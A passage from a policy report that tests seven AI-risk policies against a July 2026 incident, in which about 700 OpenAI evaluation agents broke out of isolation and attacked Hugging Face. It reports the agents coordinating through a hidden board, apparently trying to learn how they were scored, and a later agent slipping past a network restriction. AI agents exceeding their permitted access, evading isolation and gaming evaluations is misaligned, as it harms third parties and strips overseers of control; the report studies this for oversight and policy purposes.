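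Five of the seven policies mainly target the hazard. None requires hospitals, water companies or software suppliers to strengthen their defences against AI, which Bernardi and colleagues want more effort put into. Other laws, such as ordinary cybersecurity rules, may require this without mentioning AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides a real case for testing these policies. OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of a large group of AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. From 11 to 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

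METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the hazard was a tendency of the systems, not a harmful customer.

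| Step | Part of the risk | Policy in force in July | Policy not yet in force in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI develops agents with strong cyber abilities | Hazard | SB 53's published framework; the EU's duty to assess risk | OpenAI's pauses |
| The agents can reach more than OpenAI intended | Exposure | SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use | Illinois' audits; the accord's outside auditors; California's proposed testing during development |
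| They coordinate and attack | Hazard | None of the seven directly | California's proposed shutdown power |
| Hugging Face's defences fail | Vulnerability | None of the seven | Early access to Astra's cyber abilities, if defenders like Hugging Face get it |
| The companies discover the attack and inform others | Response | SB 53's incident reports, if the definition applies | New York's 72-hour deadline, from January 2027; a wider definition proposed in California |

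SB 53 addresses more of these steps than any other policy then in force, but mostly by requiring documents. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A good summary might have led an official to ask how OpenAI isolated its agents, but the act gave the state no power to inspect the test beforehand or stop it.

It is also unclear whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident. Damage to computers without death or injury doesn't meet the test for loss of control. The clause on models that deceive their developers might apply to agents that hid their cooperation, but lawyers could argue about whether its exception for tests covers an evaluation of cyber abilities. Governor Newsom evidently saw a gap, since his order of 18 September asked experts how to widen the definition to include incidents like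 this one, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports.

Even a clear duty to report would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July. If the reporting period had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 23 July and California's 4 August. Reporting can help prevent the next attack if somebody uses the report to change how developers run their tests.

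Several policies in the table have no effect on this pathway. Export controls don't affect an American company that already has its chips. Restrictions on Astra's customers wouldn't have stopped agents inside OpenAI's own evaluation. The EU's rules could have influenced OpenAI's safeguards if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI offered or planned to offer in Europe, but the rules are harder to apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Insurance might have helped if an insurer had insisted on testing the isolation before covering the company.

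A check on exposure like the one Stix and colleagues recommend would have been the most direct remedy. Before the evaluation, somebody would have listed everything the agents could reach, asked whether they needed it, and tested whether the limits held. An Illinois auditor could do this from 2027 if the developer's safety framework promises such a check. California's November proposal comes closer, because it would require independent testing both before and after deployment.

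The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that the early steps of a loss-of-control pathway can happen. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a deviation, because people contained it and the known damage was limited. For a global catastrophe, the harm would also have had to spread through many systems while attempts to stop it failed, and the attack is much weaker evidence about how likely those later steps are.

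If OpenAI's August measures had isolated its agents, none should have got out soon afterwards. But on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced the wider pause. Its monitoring had therefore improved enough to catch one agent, but the limits on what its agents could reach had failed again.
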